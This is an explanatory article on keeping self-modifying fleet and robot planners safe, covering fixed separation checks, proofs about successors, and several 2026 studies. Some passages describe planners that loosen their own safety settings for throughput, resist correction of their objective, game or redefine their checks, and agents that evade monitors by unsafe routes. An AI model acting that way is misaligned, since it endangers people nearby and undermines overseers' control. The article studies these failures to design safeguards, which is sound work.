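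The theorem protects only the utility function, so a fleet's separation distance may be left unprotected. Suppose a planner's objective is the number of deliveries per hour, and it can edit the separation distance. Lowering the distance from 2 metres to 1.8 would allow 10 more deliveries an hour but cause one collision every ten hours. Each collision would block an aisle and prevent 30 deliveries, an average loss of 3 an hour, so the net gain is 7 deliveries an hour. A realistic planner makes the edit, and preserving its objective requires it to, because the objective counts collisions only as lost deliveries.

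Now suppose the designer builds the limit into the objective by subtracting 2 deliveries each time two vehicles come within 2 metres of each other. If the edit would cause five such approaches an hour, it now loses a net 3 deliveries an hour, so the planner leaves the setting unchanged. But the planner would still make an edit that allowed 20 more deliveries an hour with the same number of approaches and collisions. A large enough gain can outweigh a penalty of any fixed size, whereas the fixed check forbids the approach whatever the gain.

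If the objective penalizes approaches closer than the *configured* distance, the planner can remove the penalty by lowering that distance. Everitt and colleagues note a similar gap in their own result, which does not rule out an agent tampering with the information its utility function receives.

Their theorem also assumes a perfectly rational agent that knows which of its actions modify itself. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) show in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* that the harmlessness result no longer holds when rationality is bounded. Every real planner is bounded because it has little time to compute and an imperfect model of the floor. It might loosen its rule because it underestimates how often vehicles will collide.

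People can also select for such edits even if the planner doesn't reason about its own future. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues) describes recent coding agents that edit their own code through a search that favours versions with higher benchmark scores. A search that ranked fleet planners by deliveries per hour would favour versions with a looser separation rule, unless the ranking or a fixed check ruled them out.

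Building the limit into the objective can also make the limit harder to correct. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent resists changes to its utility function, even when the designer specified the function wrongly. If the operator discovers that loads overhang the vehicles and the limit should be 2.5 metres, a planner with a 2-metre limit in its objective has a reason to prevent the correction. Putting the limit in a separate check avoids this conflict because the operator can change the check without changing the planner's objective.

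### Approving a successor

A planner that rewrites itself completely raises a harder problem than one that edits a setting, because it has to determine whether its successor will be safe without being able to work through every decision the successor will make. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats this as the problem of making an agent's reasoning about its future versions reliable.

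An obvious standard is for a planner to act only when it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. Suppose such a planner must approve a successor that follows the same standard. The successor will act on proofs that the present planner hasn't checked. To approve it in advance, the planner must prove inside T that whenever T proves an action is safe, the action really is safe.

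Löb's theorem rules this out. If T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true", then T can also prove S. A system that could prove such a statement for every S could therefore prove every S, including false ones. The planner can approve a successor that uses a weaker formal system, but then each generation can prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

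Later work partly solves this problem. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) builds on a proof that certain agents can approve similar successors in environments about which they can prove some basic properties. The paper shows that one kind of causal model is such an environment. A busy warehouse floor, with people and faulty sensors, is much harder to describe in those terms.

A fixed geometric check avoids the obstacle because it doesn't evaluate the successor's reasoning. It compares each proposed trajectory with the neighbours' trajectories and backup sets, and accepts it only if all the distances are large enough. The proof that accepted trajectories are safe covers every possible proposal, whether it comes from a reliable planner, a faulty one or a random number generator. In R3R, the part of the plan that heads for the goal needs no guarantee of its own, so an operator could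 replace the software that produces that part as often as every second. Neither planner has to prove anything about the other, even if the successor is far more capable than the planner that wrote it.

The planner must not be able to edit the check, falsify the positions and trajectories the check receives, or send the motors commands that bypass it. A planner that reports its vehicle 3 metres from its true position can pass a correct check and still cause a collision. A fixed check also can't approve a better version of itself, so when a fleet adds vehicles that are larger or slower to stop, engineers have to prove a new check correct and manage the changeover from outside the system.

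## What is known about planners that rewrite their own rules or code?

A fixed separation check leaves the rest of the planner free to change. In 2026, researchers had AI coding agents write a warehouse planner around such a check. The agents finished before anyone could put the planner on a robot, so there was time to test it and prove properties of it. Other recent systems add or revise rules while they operate, which leaves much less time to examine a new rule before a machine follows it. Fleet operators also change the rules of vehicles already in use by sending them new software.

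### A warehouse planner written by coding agents

In *Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, Eder, Emmanouil and colleagues (2026) used detailed simulations of real warehouses from KNAPP, a maker of warehouse automation. The robots drive along lanes, turn on the spot, dock at storage columns and climb them to fetch goods.

The researchers gave a coding agent the simulator and a specification. The specification required the planner to provably complete, under stated assumptions, every goal it accepted, unless someone withdrew or replaced the goal. The agent could choose the rest of the design. It changed the code, ran simulations, and used the results to choose the next change. It rejected any version that did not compile, failed its tests for collisions, deadlock and computing time, or did not raise throughput in longer simulations. The language models ran only during this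 search, and the finished planner is ordinary compiled code.

The first version completed almost no orders because it moved the robots nearly one at a time. Later versions let many robots move at once, but throughput stalled at about 445 orders an hour because robots took long detours around corridors that were about to clear. Newer coding models fixed this, and the final version reached 775 orders an hour. The search took 178 hours and cost about $4,800 in model fees.

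KNAPP's own planner completed 488 orders an hour on the same map, with the same 65 robots and incoming orders, so the new planner completed 58.9% more. KNAPP had tuned its planner for that floor plan, which makes it a strong baseline. However, the agent had also developed its planner on that map, so some of the gain may be specific to that map.

On five other maps, the new planner outperformed KNAPP's by 18.5% to more than 600%, but these comparisons are unfair because KNAPP's planner needs engineers to set lane directions, travel costs and stopping rules for each floor plan, and they had not done so for these five. The results do show that the new planner can run on different floor plans without such tuning. It also ran with 16 robots on an artificial map that the agent had not used during the search, with no recorded collisions in eight runs.

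### Free heuristics above a fixed check

The planner, CGAR, has two layers. The upper layer proposes motions using whatever heuristics raise throughput. For example, a robot waits instead of taking a detour if the traffic ahead will clear by itself. The lower layer determines which proposed motions the robots execute.

The lower layer relies on a set of parking places on the floor, called core nodes, and fixed paths between them. The software chooses these from the map at start-up. From then on it always stores a recovery plan, a sequence of motions that would bring every robot back to a core node of its own. A robot may start on a new path only if three things are true:

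- The space that the robot sweeps through along the path does not overlap the space swept by any other path in progress.
- That space does not overlap any robot that is standing still.
- A recovery plan will exist once all the motions under way, including the new one, have finished.

The software limits its search for a recovery plan and rejects the path if it finds none. It may therefore reject a harmless path, but running out of time never causes it to approve a path.

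### Why the robots cannot overlap

The proof that robots never collide starts from the fact that a robot on an approved path stays inside the space the path sweeps, including its end, until it gets approval for another. For any two robots, the more recent approval required a check that found no overlap between the new path and the other robot's path, or the other robot's body if it was standing still. If both paths start at the same moment, the check compares them with each other, so the two robots cannot touch in either case.

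This argument does not depend on timing. A robot that stops halfway for a minute is still inside its own space, so lateness does no harm, though it would break a plan based on clock times. The drawback is that a robot reserves its whole path until it reaches the end. If a path is 6 metres long and takes 6 seconds, no other robot may cross the first metre until all 6 seconds have passed, even though the robot left that metre after about one second. CGAR limits this waiting by approving only short paths.

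The theorem guarantees only that the robots do not overlap, so they may still pass very close to each other. To guarantee a gap of 10 centimetres, a designer would have to enlarge every swept space by 5 centimetres on all sides. The proof also assumes that each robot stays in the space the software calculated for it. The guarantee does not cover a robot that skids out of its lane or whose load sticks out further than the model allows.

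### Why every order gets finished

Eder and colleagues also prove that the planner completes every goal in finite time unless someone withdraws or replaces it. The software checks the first five of the theorem's eight conditions on the map at start-up, and the proof assumes the other three.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| K1 | Robots parked on different core nodes do not overlap |
| K2 | The fixed path between two core nodes stays clear of robots parked on any other |
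| K3 | A robot can get from any core node to any other along the fixed paths |
| K4 | There are more core nodes than robots |
| K5 | For each fixed path used to advance a robot from node u to node v, at least as many core nodes as there are robots can be reached from v without passing u |
| E1 | Every motion and every service, such as loading, finishes in finite time |
| E2 | The robots start apart, with a recovery plan |
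| E3 | Every goal has a core node from which a robot can reach it and return without touching any other core node |

All six warehouse maps passed the start-up checks. CGAR could not run on a map that failed one of them.

If the same goal remains the oldest unfinished one for too long, CGAR stops normal routing. The robots finish their current motions and follow the stored recovery plan back to the core nodes. They then shift one at a time, like tiles in a sliding puzzle, until the robot with the oldest goal reaches the node next to that goal.

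A small example shows why K5 is needed as well as K4. Suppose three robots stand on nodes 1, 2 and 3 of a one-way ring of four nodes, and the robot on node 1 needs to move to node 2. The robot on node 3 moves to node 4 and the one on node 2 moves to node 3, which frees node 2. Now suppose the four nodes lie along a dead-end corridor, with robots on nodes 2, 3 and 4. There is still one more node than robots, but the robot on node 2 cannot advance to node 3 because the only free node is behind it. K5 rules out this layout because the three robots need three nodes that can be reached from node 3 without passing node 2, and only nodes 3 and 4 can.

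The "finite time" in the theorem can be long. The proof allows up to (m − 1) × n moves between core nodes to bring one robot to its goal, where m is the number of core nodes and n the number of robots. The artificial map has 17 core nodes and 16 robots, so one goal could take up to 256 moves. At 5 seconds per move, every other order could wait about 21 minutes. The theorem guarantees that no order waits forever, but it doesn't guarantee the high throughput, which comes from the heuristics.

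The theorem as written also does not fully cover the map that produced the 58.9% gain. On that map, 16 storage columns meet E3 only if one or two extra core nodes are empty. Eder and colleagues say the argument extends to such cases if the robots first clear those nodes, but they left this out to keep the proof simple.

### Who checks the check?

The proof assumes that the checks on swept space and the recovery plan are implemented correctly. Coding agents wrote the planner's code, so this assumption applies to software that no person wrote line by line. Tests and simulations give some evidence that the checks are correct, but only for the situations that arise in them.

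The search could favour mistakes that raise the score. If a bug made the swept spaces slightly too small, robots could pass closer together and complete more orders, so the faulty version would score better than a correct one. The search would keep it unless a test or the simulator detected the error. A separate collision detector in the simulator would help, provided it did not use the same faulty calculation.

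Such a bug would also be hard to find by reading the program. Eder and colleagues observe that the agent optimised only for performance and added closely connected heuristics as it fixed one problem after another, which made the code hard for developers to audit or modify. They suggest that future searches penalise complexity or periodically tidy the code.

The two layers should make the audit smaller, because a mistake in a heuristic can slow the robots but cannot make them collide. An auditor could focus on the lower layer, as long as its code is clearly separate from the rest. A stronger remedy would be to prove the lower layer's code correct with a theorem prover and lock it before the search begins.

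The same paper includes a planner without this protection. A coding agent wrote it for a grid-based robot competition, and it completed 35% more tasks than the stronger of two leading entries on the densest test, which had 800 robots on 819 free cells. Eder and colleagues tested the planner for collisions but proved no theorem about it.

### Driving rules added on the road

*REINS* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving planner that adds to its own rules as it drives. A language model writes the rules, and the planner keeps them in a database. Under a typical rule, the car slows down if it would hit the vehicle ahead within 3.5 seconds and the gap is under 40 metres. When no stored rule fits the situation well, the language model proposes a new one. Because a proposal takes about 1.6 seconds, the car uses a fallback action in the meantime.

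Before storing a new rule, the planner uses a model trained on driving data to predict what will happen over the next few steps if the car follows the rule. It accepts the rule if the rule's own conditions hold at every predicted step.

This test does not show that the action is safe, and the published formula can favour the wrong action. Suppose a rule applies when a collision is less than 2 seconds away. The car is 18 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second, so a collision is 1.8 seconds away. If the rule's action is to brake at 6 metres per second squared, then after one second the gap is 11 metres and the closing speed is 4 metres per second. A collision is now 2.75 seconds away, so the condition no longer holds and the planner rejects the rule. If the rule's action is to carry on, a collision is 0.8 seconds away after one second. The condition holds throughout, so the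 planner accepts the rule. The software may use a more sensible test than the published formula. A second check compares the predicted outcomes of several actions each time the car acts, but it only picks the action with the best score, which may still lead to a collision.

The numbers in a new rule can also drift if the planner sets them from recent traffic. For example, it might define "too close" as 1.5 standard deviations below the average gap. If the recent average is 40 metres with a standard deviation of 10, "too close" means under 25 metres. In dense traffic with an average of 20 metres and a standard deviation of 4, it means under 14 metres. A rule written in dense traffic would permit a much smaller gap, even though nobody had decided to loosen the limit.

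In simulation, adding rules made the car safer. Over 1,000 highway runs, the database grew from 88 to 145 rules, and 5.7% of runs included a collision, compared with 9.6% when the original rules stayed fixed. An audit found that 54 of the 57 new rules were consistent with driving guidelines. The other three were too specific and never applied again.

In Cui and colleagues' highway tests, the planner obeyed its active rules at 99.6% of steps, but about one run in 18 ended in a collision. Even following every rule does not guarantee that the car will avoid a collision. A separation theorem would exclude every collision as long as its assumptions held. Across all their tests, Cui and colleagues report collisions in 5.7% to 9.5% of runs. The traffic was deliberately difficult, but they say these rates are not good enough for deployment.

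### Robot skills tested by a model checker

*VASO* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter check. Its system revises robot skills, which are reusable instructions for tasks such as finding an object or flying in a square. It then tests the plans each skill produces with a model checker, a program that searches every possible run of a system for one that breaks a rule.

The rules are written in temporal logic, which describes how events may follow one another. One rule requires the robot to stop at the next step whenever it sees a person, and another keeps its speed below 0.5 metres per second. These general rules stay fixed, but a language model may revise the skill's goal, the template for its plans, and the code that translates sensor readings and commands into the terms the rules use.

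The model checker first checks that the skill's goal does not contradict the general rules. It then tests a plan. If the plan breaks a rule, the system sends that rule to the language model, which revises the skill. On a small ground robot and a quadcopter, the revised skills reached 97.2% compliance after fewer than 100 training samples.

The 97.2% figure is an average over rules, because the paper scores each plan by the fraction of rules it satisfies. If each plan faces five rules, that average could mean that one plan in seven breaks one of them. An operator can refuse to run any plan that fails, but then needs a safe fallback for the robot.

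A plan that passes the model checker is guaranteed to satisfy the rules only if the translation code is correct. If this code counts the robot as stopped as soon as its commanded speed is zero, the model checker will approve a plan in which the robot is still rolling towards a person. Yang and colleagues state that a language model writes this code, that nobody verifies it, and that an error in it can invalidate the guarantee. Somewhat reassuringly, they found that plans scored about as well with this code as with hand-written translation code.

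The system may also revise the translation code while trying to reduce violations. A revision that changes what counts as "stopped" could remove a violation without changing how the robot moves. The wording of the rules would stay the same, as it does when someone edits the distance in a separation rule's settings.

Language models also make mistakes when they write rules in formal languages. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of agents built on language models. On one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of the models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language kept the intended meaning. A model checker can confirm that a plan satisfies a mistranslated rule, but the plan may still break the rule that people intended.

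None of the rules in VASO's tests sets a distance between two vehicles, and the method checks skills that run one at a time. Yang and colleagues leave the case of several robots sharing a space to future work.

### An inspector that changes as it works

*A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that goes further and retrains the checker itself during operation. The system controls a robot arm at a table and keeps a growing list of written safety rules, such as moving scissors out of the way before reaching past them. The checker, called the Safety Inspector, is a model that reads both images and text. It examines each plan and either passes it or proposes corrections. If another model approves the corrections, the system adds any new rules to the list and retrains the Inspector on the corrections.

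Three versions of the Inspector made the right decision on 90% to 98% of 390 plans from new scenes. The best version was wrong about nine times. An operator would also need to know how many of those errors were approvals of unsafe plans, because wrongly rejecting a safe plan only causes a delay.

During continued retraining, the system worked through 50 scenes in five groups of ten. People judged the final plan both safe and complete in 3, 4, 2, 2 and 5 scenes, in order by group. The groups are too small, and differ too much in difficulty, to show a trend. Wu and colleagues did not measure the Inspector separately at each stage, so the results do not show whether it became stricter or more lenient.

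If a safety check can be edited, the separation proof still holds only if each new version rejects every plan the old one would have rejected. Retraining a neural network doesn't guarantee this, because the network may make fewer mistakes overall but still accept some plans it used to reject. Wu and colleagues state that their method does not replace low-level collision avoidance or formal verification. A robot that used it would still need a separate, fixed check on its motions.

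### Losses over repeated updates

A system that changes itself many times can also get worse. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, 2026) reviews systems that learn from their own experience in reasoning, image generation, web navigation and robot manipulation. None of this evidence comes from vehicle fleets, and most of it measures task performance rather than safety.

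In one simulated run of a robot system called SEAR, the robot wrote and saved its own test of whether it had succeeded. The test gave the wrong answer in 91% of later attempts. In other experiments with the same system, one language model succeeded at 46.9% of tasks without a library of saved skills, 42.4% with a library it had written itself, and 60.6% with a library written by a different model. Saved experience can therefore help or harm, depending on its quality.

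An independent check reduces such errors. Jiang cites a study in which a system created its own training questions. When a model judged the answers, 18% of those it kept were wrong, compared with 5.6% when a program computed them. A fleet can similarly measure distances with a fixed program instead of relying on the planner to judge whether its own plan is safe.

Jiang finds documented cases of robot manipulation systems that got worse after an update or that saved false information. Other dangers in that field, such as a system learning over many rounds to exploit errors in its own scoring, are still inferred rather than documented. So it is unclear how often a self-modifying fleet planner would get worse, but an operator can guard against this by testing each new version on a fixed set of cases and keeping the old version if the new one does worse.

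### Rules changed by the operator

People have already loosened the driving rules of vehicles on public roads. In early 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars in the United States because a test version of its driver-assistance software, FSD Beta, let them roll through some junctions where every road has a stop sign, at up to 5.6 miles per hour. According to Tesla's recall report to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, a car did this only if it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. Tesla had introduced the function in 2020 and removed it through a software update. The company said it knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the function.

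Although the rule concerned stop signs, loosening it raises the same problem as loosening a separation rule. Other drivers at such a junction expect every car to stop, and may pull out because they do. The condition that nobody was nearby was meant to prevent conflicts, but it depended on the car's cameras and software detecting everyone. The case also shows how quickly an operator can loosen or restore a rule for a whole fleet.

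No deployed fleet is publicly known to have loosened its own separation rule. The planner by Eder and colleagues and the driving planner in REINS have run only in simulation, and the other experiments that used physical robots each involved a single machine. But outsiders can't see when a setting has changed, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that no fleet has loosened its rule.

### What the safeguards leave unproved

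CGAR follows the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001. It pairs a complex controller that has not been proved safe, and can therefore change freely, with a simple controller that has been proved safe. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the vehicle reaches a state from which that controller could no longer keep it safe.

The design works only if the monitor switches early enough. A vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. If the monitor checks every 0.2 seconds, the vehicle can travel another 2 metres between checks, so the monitor must switch while at least 12 metres of floor ahead are free. It must switch even earlier if the vehicle may accelerate or its brakes respond slowly.

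A fleet also needs fallbacks that are safe when used together. The two aircraft that circled in opposite directions lacked them. CGAR avoids this problem by using a single recovery plan for all the robots, but that requires one planner that has every robot's position.

Another safeguard tests whether the real world still matches the model in the proof. ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, takes a model verified by a theorem prover and derives conditions that a vehicle can check as it drives. Some conditions test whether a proposed command is one the proof allows, and others test whether the latest measurements could have followed from the previous ones under the model.

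Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, 40.4 metres apart, which is the safe following distance if the car ahead never brakes harder than 8 metres per second squared. The monitor measures the leading car losing 1 metre per second in a tenth of a second, so it is braking at 10 metres per second squared. This exceeds the model's limit, and the safe distance should have been about 5 metres longer. The rear car can still stop in time if it brakes at 4.4 metres per second squared instead of the minimum of 4. The monitor detects the problem, but it does not guarantee that the rear car can brake harder than the minimum, which the car must do to avoid a collision.

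Measurement noise makes such a test harder. If each speed measurement may be wrong by 0.1 metres per second, a braking rate calculated from two measurements a tenth of a second apart may be wrong by 2 metres per second squared. The monitor must then either miss some real violations or raise many false alarms.

According to a review by Dantas and colleagues, monitors are also the most developed way to restrain agents built on language models, but the guarantees monitors provide cover only single steps or short periods. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The review rates the evidence for most of its main findings as very uncertain, and those findings often rest on one or two studies. For vehicles, a monitor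 should therefore require a safe continuation at every step, as R3R and CGAR do, rather than only block the next unsafe move.

Write protection keeps the planner from editing the check. An operator can run the check on a separate processor whose memory the planner cannot change, and accept only digitally signed updates. The protection has to cover both the check's code and the settings it reads, such as the separation distance. For a system like VASO, it also has to cover the code that decides what counts as "stopped".

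None of this proves that the protected check is correct, and write protection makes a mistake in it slower to fix. The people who hold the signing key can still approve a looser rule. Protected settings also do not update automatically when conditions change, so if wear reduces a vehicle's braking deceleration from 5 metres per second squared to 4, a protected setting of 5 becomes wrong.

Even a correct new rule needs a coordinated changeover, in which every vehicle gives up room before any vehicle takes more. This assumes the operator knows which vehicles are in the fleet. If 99 of 100 vehicles confirm the change and the last is parked with a flat battery, the operator can wait for it or drop it from the list. Dropping it is safe only if a version check at start-up prevents it from driving until it has the new rule.

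No one has a complete list of the vehicles on public roads, and no operator can lock them all out. A manufacturer therefore has to assume that some vehicles will always follow an older rule, and can safely make only changes that are compatible with it.
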